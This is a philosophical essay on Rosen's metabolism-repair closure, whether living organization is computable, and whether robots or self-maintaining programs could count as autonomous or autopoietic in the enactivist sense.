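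It is less obvious that B can do β's job. Rosen suggested that a product of metabolism, together with f, could determine which repair map had turned that product into f. Suppose every possible repair map multiplies its input by some number. If a map turned 2 into 6, it must have multiplied by 3, so we can recover the map from its input and output. But if it turned 0 into 0, it could have been any of them. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) concludes that, contrary to Rosen's suggestion, the replication map does not follow from the other two, and that he should simply have postulated it. Closure would then be a hypothesis about organisms, which is enough for a biologist's purposes.

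### The step that carries the argument

Rosen called a function simulable if a Turing machine can take any input on which the function is defined and halt after finitely many steps with the right output. A mechanism, in his terminology, is a system whose models are all simulable. He argued by contradiction that organisms are not mechanisms. Combining the outline in Chu and Ho's *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* (2007) with the account by Mossio and colleagues, the argument runs roughly as follows:

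1. Suppose that a system closed to efficient causation is a mechanism.
2. A mechanism is fractionable, meaning that we can analyse it into separate parts and recover the whole by putting the parts together again.
3. A mechanism also has a largest model, which contains everything there is to know about it, including its circle of causes.
4. In that circle, B is both what metabolism makes and what makes Φ. If the system is fractionable, these must be two separate parts.
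5. The part that makes Φ then needs a maker of its own. That maker also has two jobs, so it splits in turn, and the regress that closure was supposed to stop begins again.
6. No largest model can therefore contain the circle, so the system is not a mechanism.

The regress depends on fractionability, because it never starts if one thing can be both a product and a maker. Compilers give us good reason to think that one thing can be both. A compiler translates source code into a runnable program, and many compilers can translate their own source code. The resulting file, as a whole, is both a product of compiling and a tool for it.

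Chu and Ho reject fractionability on mathematical grounds. Describing a ball by both its weight and its colour gives more information than either description alone, but it doesn't divide the ball into a heavy part and a coloured part. Chu and Ho prove that any finite system with more than three states has descriptions that combine in this way without corresponding to separate parts. So even for machines, analysis is not always the reverse of synthesis.

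Chu and Ho also deny that every machine has a largest model of the kind Rosen needed. Two cellular automata can have the same grid and the same rules, but one starts in an arrangement that makes it work as a Turing machine, while the other starts at random and almost certainly does not. A list of all the states the grid can take is the same for both, so it doesn't show which one is a Turing machine. This objection is weaker, because a defender of Rosen could include the starting arrangement in the model. Rosen's former student Aloisius Louie has rejected Chu and Ho's criticisms as wrong and irrelevant. Even if Louie is right about the largest model, Rosen's argument still depends on fractionability.

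### A ring of three programs

A very small example satisfies all three of Rosen's equations. Take three programs:

- f: whatever the input, return B.
- B: whatever the input, return Φ.
- Φ: whatever the input, return f.

The program f produces B when given A, B produces Φ when given f, and Φ produces f when given B. Each of the three programs is therefore the output of another, and every run finishes immediately.

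The regress appears only if each program has to contain a complete copy of what it returns. Then the text of f would contain the text of B, which would contain the text of Φ, which would contain the text of f, and so on without end. The programs avoid this by referring to one another by name. They could even print one another's full text instead, because code can reconstruct a text without storing a literal copy of it.

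Mossio and colleagues prove the general point in the lambda calculus, a formal language in which any expression can serve as a function, an input or an output. It can compute exactly what Turing machines can. They write (fA) for the result of applying f to A. Substituting Rosen's equations into one another leaves a single condition on f:

f = ((fA)f)(fA)

The right-hand side applies an operation, G, to f, so the condition is f = G(f). An f that satisfies this is a fixed point of G. The lambda calculus has an operator, Y, that constructs a fixed point for any operation, because YG = G(YG). Setting f = YG therefore solves the equation, and B and Φ follow from f. Such circularity need not be paradoxical. For example, a program that returns whatever it is given satisfies the simpler equation f = f(f), because it returns itself when given itself.

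Neither that program nor the ring of three resembles a metabolism. Mossio and colleagues say the same of their own solution, which they offer only as proof that computable solutions exist. They add that unlimited other solutions exist and that some may make biological sense. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) accepts that the lambda calculus solves the equations.

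### The reply of Cárdenas and colleagues

According to Gatherer and Galpin's *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra* (2013), Cárdenas and colleagues made two objections to this solution. One is that it misrepresents Rosen's system by using B for two different things. In Rosen's scheme, B is everything that metabolism produces, but only some of those products are catalysts, written b, which renew Φ. A cell's waste, for instance, belongs to B but produces nothing.

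This complaint is fair for both the equations and the three programs, but it doesn't show that a more faithful version would be uncomputable. A program could return a list of products and run only those that are catalysts. Cárdenas and colleagues themselves described two systems that meet Rosen's requirements, one that only manipulates numbers and one that is a plausible network of chemical reactions. Some of them also helped simulate a simple metabolism-repair system on a computer, as Cornish-Bowden, Piedrafita Fernández and colleagues report in *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure*.

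They also object that Rosen required a computation to halt. The solution f = YG never does, because evaluating f always requires evaluating f again. Mossio and colleagues had anticipated this objection. In the standard theory, a computable function may be undefined for some inputs, and a machine that computes it may run forever on those inputs. If Rosen meant something narrower by "computable", his proof may be correct in his own terms, but Gatherer and Galpin think the narrower meaning severely weakens his claim about life. An operating system is also meant to keep running, and people don't consider it uncomputable for that reason. The ring of three programs also shows that closure does not require endless computation.

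Another defence, from Louie and others, is that closure is uncomputable because it is impredicative. An impredicative definition picks something out by referring to a collection that includes it, as "the tallest person in the room" does. Mossio and colleagues answer that Rosen's equations are circular but not impredicative. They add that impredicative definitions can be computable anyway, as in System F, a programming formalism that logicians built on them. Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey, who had used this defence, conceded in 2008 that impredicativity does not imply uncomputability.

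*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still treats it as proved that closure can't be computed, citing Louie's more rigorous version of Rosen's mathematics. It stresses that closure is all or nothing, so adding mechanical parts to a system never gradually produces it. Short straight lines can approximate a curve as closely as we like without ever becoming curved. Closure may well be all or nothing, but that doesn't make it uncomputable. A ring of programs is also either closed or not, and a programmer can close it by changing one line.

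### Modelling a cause and simulating it

Rosen accepted that computers can imitate organisms. He distinguished a simulation, which reproduces a system's behaviour, from a model, whose causes must match the system's. A Turing machine has only one efficient cause, its reading head, which it does not make. Everything else in the machine, including whatever represents an enzyme, is material for the head to work on. Mossio and colleagues accept this argument and agree that "life itself" is uncomputable in this sense, claiming only that closure can be simulated.

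But a program that simulates an engine also turns causes into material, since the cylinder walls become data that the computer works on. Rosen's distinction is a version of the one between simulation and realization, and it gives no special reason to call organisms uncomputable and engines computable.

In their own simulation, Gatherer and Galpin treated A, B, f and Φ as four kinds of molecule, kept A at 1,000, and let the others react and decay. The numbers settled at about 495 free molecules of B, 286 of f and 577 of Φ, with a few more bound together in mid-reaction. With other settings, the averaged equations gave a steady state, but one run that included chance events "died" at time 500, after which nothing reacted. Rosen had held that systems of this kind have no states, whereas any simulation passes through a sequence of states. Gatherer and Galpin left that issue unresolved and did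 not conclude that they had refuted him.

Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, thinks enactivists should take the side of the simulations here. Some enactivists have relied on Rosen's argument, but it treats living systems as independent of both time and material, which enactivists reject. Korbak shows that the argument fails once we add time. To see why, let each map at step t + 1 depend only on what exists at step t:

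Bₜ₊₁ = fₜ(A), fₜ₊₁ = Φₜ(Bₜ), Φₜ₊₁ = Bₜ(fₜ)

If production happens in sequence, no component has to exist before it is made. Existing components make the next enzymes, and a computer can work through these steps in order. Something must supply the first components, but that is true of real cells too, since every cell we know of came from an earlier one.

López-Díaz and Gershenson interpret Rosen more sympathetically, as showing that sequential models of computation cannot capture self-reference. They connect his systems to a formalism in which several machines exchange messages. This formalism may represent a cell more clearly, but a sequential computer can simulate several ordinary machines by alternating between them.

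### Organisms that change their own variables

Even with time added, Rosen's equations still assume that the list of variables is the same at every step. A model's state space is the set of all combinations of values that its variables can take. For two chemical concentrations it is a plane, and a third concentration adds a third dimension. If an organism creates new variables as it lives, a modeller may not be able to specify the space in advance.

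Enactivists have used this idea against Karl Friston's free energy principle. The principle holds that anything that persists must keep to a limited range of states, and does so by acting as if to minimize free energy, which is an upper limit on how surprising its sensory states are. The mathematics assumes that the system has a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which all influence between inside and outside must pass. It also assumes that the probability of finding the system in each state settles to a constant value, even as energy flows through the system.

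*Laying down a forking path* (Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, 2022) argues that these assumptions conflict with enactivism. Friston and others had claimed that the free energy principle explains autopoiesis, or even subsumes it. Di Paolo and colleagues reply that this confuses an organism's organization with its structure. An autopoietic system has to regenerate the network of processes that produces it, but a system can keep returning to the same states without doing that. A Markov blanket is also not the same as a boundary that the system makes for itself.

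Their deeper objection is that an agent's dependence on its history is incompatible with the steady state that the free energy principle assumes. In enactivism, an agent regulates its coupling with its surroundings by changing the coupling's parameters and constraints. Over time, this can change which variables matter and even the laws that describe the agent's behaviour. A child who learns to ride a bicycle acquires new ways of being off balance and new ways to recover. What she can learn next depends on what she has already learned, so there may be no fixed set of states to which she keeps returning. Di Paolo and colleagues note that they are criticizing the principle as it stood at the time and have no proof that a later version could not deal with the problem.

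They also do not claim that organisms are uncomputable, and that conclusion would not follow from a changing set of variables alone. Suppose a bacterium acquires a gene for a new enzyme, which makes a molecule the cell has never contained. A model with one variable for each known molecule cannot represent it, but a program could represent molecules as arrangements of atoms, apply rules for how they react, and create a new variable whenever a new arrangement appeared. Programs routinely create variables as they run. To show that life is uncomputable, one would have to show that no rule could generate the variables that matter.

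Stuart Kauffman has argued that nobody could have listed beforehand the new uses that evolution finds for old parts, or written a rule to generate them. For example, the lungs of some early fish became swim bladders, which control buoyancy. He makes a similar point about a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or prop open a door, and which has no complete list of uses.

Kauffman may be right that we could not have predicted swim bladders. But a simulation of the fish's molecules would not need a variable called "buoyancy control". If its physics were accurate enough, the simulated fish would float, and biologists could work out afterwards what the organ was for. Kauffman could answer that the simulation would still leave out the function, which is what biologists want to explain. That would limit what a physical description can explain, but it would not show that the fish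 does anything a computer could not calculate.

*Naturalizing relevance realization*, a 2024 paper by the biologist Johannes Jaeger and his co-authors, combines the idea of changing variables with Rosen's closure. It describes organisms as closed to efficient causation but open to formal causation. A cell keeps producing its own efficient causes, but their specific form keeps changing, which lets organisms adapt and evolve. One of the causes, the cell's internal environment, belongs to the whole cell rather than to any of its parts. The paper concludes that agency and cognition are not computational, partly because the circle of causes is impredicative. That part of the argument needs more support, since impredicativity does not imply uncomputability.

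Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) make a more careful claim in *Genealogies of organizational closure*. They use "non-computable" to mean that no algorithm gives a complete account of how a living thing produces the conditions for its own existence, not that nobody can simulate an organism. They present this as an interpretation, not a theorem. Understood this way, it is compatible with everything Mossio and colleagues proved.

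A better argument for uncomputability may come from physics. Mossio and colleagues themselves suspect that a full model of life would be uncomputable, though not because of closure. The inside of a cell is turbulent, and a small difference in its state can grow until a step-by-step calculation no longer follows the real process. They admit there is no formal proof that this makes life uncomputable. If it does, it might make the weather uncomputable too.

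### Uncomputable roles and computable models

Suppose that Rosen was right after all. Computationalism would then be in trouble as an account of any mind that depends on a living organization, because no program could reproduce that organization. Putnam's machine functionalism would have the same problem, since a Turing machine can follow his tables. But a functionalism of causal roles would survive. We can write Rosen's closure as a Ramsey sentence:

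∃f ∃Φ ∃B (f makes B from A, and Φ makes f from B, and B makes Φ from f)

This defines each thing by what it makes and what makes it. It doesn't require that a Turing machine be able to compute f, Φ and B. Rosen set aside an organism's matter and studied its organization, so his theory looks like a functionalism about life whose central role happens to be uncomputable.

Changing variables need not be a problem for this kind of functionalist either, because a cell can stay closed while its parts change. Changing variables would be a bigger problem for Chalmers, whose definition of organization relies on a fixed list of components.

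If Rosen was wrong and closure is computable, an accurate model of a self-producing organization can exist, but running the model would not necessarily produce such an organization. Enactivists can therefore deny that software is alive without relying on Rosen's theorem.

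## Whether a physical computer could maintain its own organization

A computer running a model of a cell is a physical thing whose parts affect one another, wear out and need power, even though the program does not make a cell. Villalobos and Dewhurst argue that such a machine can have the kind of autonomy that enactivists find in the nervous system. They want only to remove one supposed conflict between enactivism and the idea that minds compute, and they take no side on whether either is true.

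Enactivists have had two main reasons for excluding computers from their account of cognition. The first is that computers seem to work with representations, whereas enactivists think that the most basic cognition involves none. Villalobos and Dewhurst answer with an account of computation that Piccinini and others developed. On this account, a device computes if it handles discrete states according to a rule, whether or not the states stand for anything. For example, a circuit that outputs a high voltage only when it receives two high voltages is computing, even if nobody has decided what the voltages mean.

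The other reason is that computers seem to be controlled from outside. Thompson's example in *Mind in Life* is a bank machine, which people design and control. *Living systems* finds two senses of autonomy in that book. In one, a system determines itself by following its own rules, and in the other, its processes form a closed circle. Villalobos and Dewhurst try to show that a Turing machine can be autonomous in both senses.

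### A machine that loops through its tape

"Is Autopoietic Enactivism a Form of Functionalism?" begins its discussion with a thermostat, treated as a temperature sensor wired to a radiator. Suppose the sensor is in one house and the radiator in another. The radiator warms the second house whenever the first is cold, but its heat never reaches the sensor. If we move both into one house, the radiator warms the air and the air acts on the sensor. The same parts now form a circle, with the air serving as a second wire. We can still call the temperature an input and the heat an output, but we could equally well start anywhere else in the circle. Maturana called this circular arrangement functional closure.

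A Turing machine has a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and a table that determines what the head writes and where it moves. The psychologist Andrew Wells pointed out in 1998 that Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating on paper, so the tape corresponds to the paper and is part of the machine's surroundings, though people usually think of it as the machine's memory. On this reading, the machine is closed in the same way as the thermostat, because what the head reads depends on what it has written and where it has moved.

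A machine can affect its own later input if it writes on the tape it reads. Suppose a machine stays on one square and follows two rules: if it reads 0 it writes 1, and if it reads 1 it writes 0. The square then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, because the machine next reads the symbol it just wrote. If it instead reads from one tape and writes on another, its output doesn't affect what it reads. When the first tape has a 0, the machine reads 0 and writes 1 at every step.

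For self-determination, Villalobos and Dewhurst rely on Maturana's idea that an outside event can trigger a change in a system, but the system's own structure determines what that change is. For example, a light touch can change what a phone's screen displays but has no effect on a marble table. Similarly, one Turing machine might respond to a 0 on the tape by erasing it and moving up, while another with a different structure leaves it alone and moves down.

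Maturana, however, thought that every physical system was self-determined in this sense, and he used tape recorders and other push-button machines as examples. The bank machine and the marble table would also qualify. Villalobos and Dewhurst have therefore shown that self-determination in Maturana's sense excludes nothing, which is a problem for enactivists who want it to separate organisms from machines. But Thompson's notion of following one's own rules also includes a normative requirement, and the Turing machine has not been shown to meet it.

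Their notion of closure is also weaker than Di Paolo and Thompson's, on which a process belongs to the network only if it would stop without another process in the network. If we jam the writing mechanism of the two-rule machine, the head keeps reading the same symbol, so writing influenced its reading but was not necessary for it. A thermostat's sensor likewise keeps responding to the air after someone removes the radiator.

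Villalobos and Dewhurst make the good reply that Thompson also describes the nervous system in the looser way. He calls it closed because what an animal senses and how it moves depend on each other. But this dependence is loose, since a paralysed animal can still see and hear. If mutual influence is enough to make the nervous system autonomous, enactivists need some other reason to exclude the Turing machine.

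Villalobos and Dewhurst then imagine a machine that comes closer to the stricter notion. It moves around on chemical fuel and computes where to find more. If it stopped computing, it would run out of fuel, and it can't compute without fuel. They think this machine would be precarious, at least to some degree, though they admit they have not dealt with norms, purposes or what makes the machine an individual. In *enactivism computation and autonomy*, Dewhurst also allows that enactivists may have other reasons for opposing computational accounts of cognition.

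### The reply in *Adaptive Behavior*

Critics replied in *Adaptive Behavior*, mainly to a companion paper in which Villalobos and Dewhurst defended computation without representation. They found combining computationalism with enactivism "problematic at best", though they did not think it impossible.

Their most direct objection to the Turing machine is that it satisfies Maturana's theory but not enactivism, which also requires adaptivity. They add that the machine's tape is a fixed, deterministic environment that could never lead to new forms of autonomy. The adaptivity objection is fair to the two-rule machine, which has nothing to regulate, but less convincing against the machine that looks for fuel, which could change its route when supplies ran low. The definition of adaptivity does not require a system to be indeterministic.

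The critics also object that computation, on Piccinini's account, does not depend on any particular medium, whereas enactivists think the living body contributes something irreplaceable to the mind. But a machine can depend on its body even if its computations could run in a different medium. The rules for planning a route to fuel could run on many kinds of circuit, but the machine would still need a body that can get there and burn the fuel.

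A third objection is that mechanists usually explain a system by dividing it into parts and finding what each part does, while enactivists treat perception and action as one continuous process. The critics note that Piccinini describes computing mechanisms as mapping inputs to outputs, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a closed Turing machine has neither. Villalobos and Dewhurst can say that an observer can label one part of the circle as input, but then either the labels that make the machine a computer depend partly on the observer, or Piccinini's rules have to be stated without those labels.

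### Behavioural and constitutive autonomy

Estrada (2018), in *Conscious Enactive Computation*, sympathizes with Villalobos and Dewhurst but thinks their argument fails as it stands. He argues that functional closure is not self-constitution, because thermostats and houses do not build themselves. He uses a distinction between behavioural and constitutive autonomy, which he credits to Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke. A machine that controls its own operation, such as a dishwasher on a timer, has behavioural autonomy. A living system has constitutive autonomy because its activity produces and sustains it. Estrada concludes that the Turing machine has only behavioural autonomy.

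Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, explain constitutive autonomy with an example from Jonas. An organism has to keep going to exist, whereas a torpedo that steers towards its target exists whether or not its feedback mechanism is running. Likewise, a robot that runs out of power remains the same robot.

Froese and Ziemke also discuss a hypothetical robot that moves around on a table and counts as successful as long as it keeps moving and doesn't fall off. Suppose the experimenter then requires it to stay on the left half. When the robot crosses the middle, it fails by the new rule, but nothing has changed for the robot. They conclude that a limit set from outside cannot give a system its own point of view. Falling off the table might damage the robot, but the experimenter could just as easily have counted that as a success.

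They propose two design principles for an artificial system that would make sense of its world:

1. The system must be able to generate its own identity as a system, at some level of description.
2. It must be able to regulate its interactions through sensing and moving in relation to a limit on its viability.

Engineers can satisfy the second principle by choosing a limit themselves, as with the table robot, but such a system would not satisfy the first. Sense-making requires the limit to come from the identity the system generates.

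Froese and Ziemke call the first principle the "hard problem of enactive AI" because it seems to rule out the usual ways of making robots. An engineer who assembles a robot has already decided what it is. An engineer who uses an evolutionary algorithm has also decided this, at least roughly, because the algorithm needs individuals to select from. Froese and Ziemke suggest that engineers should instead design surroundings in which an agent could form itself. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll, whose work they discuss, had drawn a related contrast between a watchmaker, who makes the parts first and then joins them, and a newt, which grows its organs from a single cell.

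Requiring a system to form itself may be too strict. Constitutive autonomy concerns how a system keeps itself going, and a system could do that even if someone had put together its first parts. If chemists assembled a cell molecule by molecule and it then metabolized as other cells do, the definition would give no reason to deny that it was autonomous. The self-formation requirement is better understood as advice about how to produce an autonomous system than as part of what makes it autonomous.

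The principle does not specify a material. Froese and Ziemke regard metabolism as one physical and chemical instance of a more general organization, and they leave open whether it is the only way to achieve this mode of existence. They also call it contentious whether a computational model of a constitutively autonomous system could itself be constitutively autonomous. The phrase "at some level of description" allows for a system to look autonomous from one perspective but not from another, so anyone who applies the principle to a computer must specify the level.

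### Estrada's closed paths

Estrada tries to improve on Villalobos and Dewhurst with a different kind of closure. As a machine operates, it traces a path through its state space, and the path is closed if the machine returns to an earlier state. His example is water that starts at room temperature, freezes, and then warms back to room temperature. An organism that keeps its temperature steady also returns to the same state after small disturbances. Estrada proposes identifying organisms by the processes and constraints that follow such paths, and he considers this kind of closure more fundamental than organizational closure.

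He acknowledges that closed paths are "exceedingly common" in Turing machines. In fact, a physical machine left to itself can hardly avoid them. Suppose the tape is a loop of n squares, each holding 0 or 1, and the machine has k internal states. A complete description gives its internal state, the position of its head and every symbol on the tape, so the number of possible descriptions is:

k × n × 2ⁿ

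A machine with two internal states and three squares has 48 possible descriptions. Unless it halts, it must repeat a description within 48 steps, and because its rules are deterministic, it will then follow the same path forever. Only a machine with an unlimited tape can go on indefinitely without repeating itself. But following a closed path is not enough for a system to constitute itself, since traffic lights also follow one and nobody thinks they constitute themselves.

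Real organisms fit the proposal less well. A bacterium grows, divides and accumulates damage, so it probably never returns to exactly the same molecular state. We can say it returns if we record only a few quantities, such as its acidity, but by that standard a pond that freezes every winter returns too. Estrada could require that the system return after a disturbance, but a marble in a bowl also meets that requirement.

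Estrada says that a system's own constitution determines whether its path through state space closes. This isn't true of the water in his example, which thaws because the room is warm. A path shows where a system has been but not what brought it back, and what brought it back matters more for self-constitution. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer made much the same complaint about the free energy principle.

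Estrada also takes Mossio's work to require at least two levels of closure, and suggests that the program's closed path could count as a second level, in addition to the loop between head and tape. But Montévil and Mossio require constraints that renew one another. The program's path does not renew the head, and the head does not renew the mechanism that carries out the program. Estrada adds that the depth of closure may matter less than which states a system can reach.

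Estrada's idea works better as a way of describing behaviour. For instance, people balance more easily with their eyes open. Balance is a state of the whole body in its surroundings, and the body keeps returning to it. He can therefore include the world in an account of balancing without claiming that the world helps produce the brain's activity.

### Schwitzgebel's self-repairing robot

Schwitzgebel offers a candidate that does more to maintain its own body. His *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* responds to the doubts about conscious AI that Anil Seth raises in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Seth describes autopoietic systems as continually regenerating their own material components and actively maintaining a boundary. Schwitzgebel doubts that consciousness requires autopoiesis, but argues that ordinary engineering could achieve it.

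He imagines a solar-powered robot that moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart without power. When it detects a fault in its leg, it orders a new part, scans it on arrival to check that it is compatible, releases the old one and fits the replacement. It has three processors, so if one fails, the other two can eject it and carry on until another arrives. A plastic shell separates the robot from its surroundings, and sensors inside detect light coming through cracks. If someone sends it harmful fake parts, it has to learn to tell them from real ones.

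Schwitzgebel claims that this robot is minimally autopoietic. It maintains itself and its boundary, uses outside energy to resist falling apart and, "in a sense", generates its own components. He answers the objection that its parts are delivered by saying that people also need vitamins and amino acids they cannot make. The robot could also do some simple manufacturing, such as joining three pieces into a leg. If regeneration has to be continuous, we can put the robot in acidic surroundings that eat away at its shell, and give it fine tubes that keep coating the shell with lacquer from a refillable bag.

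The electromagnets are a partial answer to Froese and Ziemke. Unlike their robot, this one loses its form when the power fails, but its modules stay intact, and someone could reassemble the robot and switch it back on. The lacquer comes closer to self-production, because the shell has no coat until the robot applies one, but the robot does not make the lacquer. Ruiz-Mirazo's distinction applies to the rest of the body, which mostly assembles itself from factory-made parts.

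Schwitzgebel's readers disagreed about the example. One thought a robot vacuum cleaner was already a real case, since it recharges itself and alerts its owner when parts need replacing. He added that it could easily order the parts and stop cleaning until someone fitted them. Another reader objected that engineers had designed all of the robot's repair routines, so the robot only carries out the engineers' maintenance. A bacterium, by contrast, produces the membrane it maintains.

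The objection about designers is weaker than the one about the membrane. A bacterium did not devise its repair enzymes either, since it inherited the genes for them. If the definition of autopoiesis concerns how a system works now, what matters is whether the robot keeps its repair routines in order. A robot that stored and corrected its own code could do that, but it does not make the arm that carries out the repairs.

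Schwitzgebel goes further and suggests that his desktop computer might already be minimally autopoietic, because it draws power, checks for errors, repels viruses and updates its operating system. The objection about designers has more force here, because programmers at other companies keep writing the updates, so the computer still depends on them after it is built. If all this counted as self-production, autopoiesis would be so easy to achieve that Seth could fairly say he had meant something else.

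In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems, which gives Schwitzgebel's general point some support. But even if machines could in principle have these properties, a machine that orders its parts might not have them.

### A program that pays for its own upkeep

Suppose a program runs on a server and earns money by translating documents. It spends the money on electricity, and when a disk begins to fail, it orders a new one, which a technician installs. It also keeps three copies of its own code and compares them every night. If a digit in one copy differs from the same digit in the other two, the program corrects it.

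The program is very good at preserving its code. Suppose that each copy of a digit has a probability p of changing between one check and the next, independently of the others. The correction goes wrong only if at least two copies have changed, which has the probability:

3p² − 2p³

If p is one in a million, this is about three in a trillion. The correcting routine is part of the code, so it also protects itself. Froese and Ziemke point out that ordinary regulators don't do this, because a thermostat keeps the temperature steady but doesn't maintain itself. However, the routine protects only the code, and it can't run if the processor fails.

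The program's contribution to the other things it needs is smaller:

| What the program needs | What the program does | What does the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Its code | Compares copies and corrects errors | The processor and disks carry out the corrections |
| Its working data | Determines how the data change | Memory circuits hold the charges that store them |
| Electricity | Earns money and pays the bill | Power stations and the grid supply it |
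| Working hardware | Detects faults and orders parts | Factories make the parts and a technician fits them |

Whether this counts as autonomy depends on the definition. If nobody else would pay the bill, the server would eventually lose power without the program, and the program would stop without the power. The server's power supply and the running of the program therefore depend on each other, so they meet Di Paolo and Thompson's criterion, as did the machine that looked for fuel. They also seem precarious, although the code would survive on the disks for years after the power went off.

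Closure of constraints is harder to achieve. The disk is a constraint because it steers the program's operation and keeps its form while doing so. But the program only orders the disk, and a factory makes it. The disk therefore depends directly on the factory's machines, which are outside the server, and only indirectly on the program. Adding the factory to the system would not produce closure, because the factory has many other customers and would go on working without this program.

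Buying things does not disqualify a system from maintaining its own organization, since people buy food. But the disk arrives in working order, like the self-repairing robot's factory-made wheels.

### The software or the whole installation

If "the program" that does the earning and ordering is the abstract code, it cannot wear out or be in danger. Olson's point about strong artificial life then counts against calling it alive, because living things change and the code that every copy shares does not.

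*Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* mentions a more promising candidate, the computer's electrical configuration, with the hardware as its environment. The configuration is at least physical, and it lasts only while the computer is on. It can also affect its supposed environment by getting a failing disk replaced. But the hardware does much more for the configuration than a pond does for a bacterium. A bacterium's own enzymes and membrane channel its chemical reactions, whereas the computer's circuits channel every change in the pattern of charges. Counting the circuits as environment therefore leaves out most of what maintains the system.

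Villalobos and Dewhurst's thermostat example suggests another reason to include the hardware. They count the air as part of the system when the thermostat's circle of influence runs through it. The program's upkeep runs through the processor, the disks and the power supply, so these would likewise be part of the system. But the same reasoning would also include the factory and the technician, so it cannot fix the boundary alone. Closure of constraints gives a stricter test, under which a part belongs only if it helps to renew the others and they help to renew it.

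On either approach, the better candidate is the physical installation, of which the running program is one part. If the program copied itself to a second server and someone then destroyed the first, the first installation would be gone, even though people would naturally say that the program had survived. The second installation would be a different system running the same code, unless the two had already been parts of one network that maintained itself.

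A program can also run on servers in several countries at once. Villalobos and Razeto-Barry's requirement that the parts stay close together would exclude such a system, though Peeters disputes that requirement. Having to make their own parts is probably a bigger obstacle for the servers than distance, because they could still exchange signals and even spare parts.

An installation that could do this would be far larger than a server. It would need its own means of collecting energy, and machines to extract and purify materials, make chips and build their own replacements. If every machine depended on others for its upkeep, and the installation regulated itself when supplies ran short, it could meet Montévil and Mossio's definition without containing a living cell. The software would then be one constraint among many, rather like DNA in a cell.
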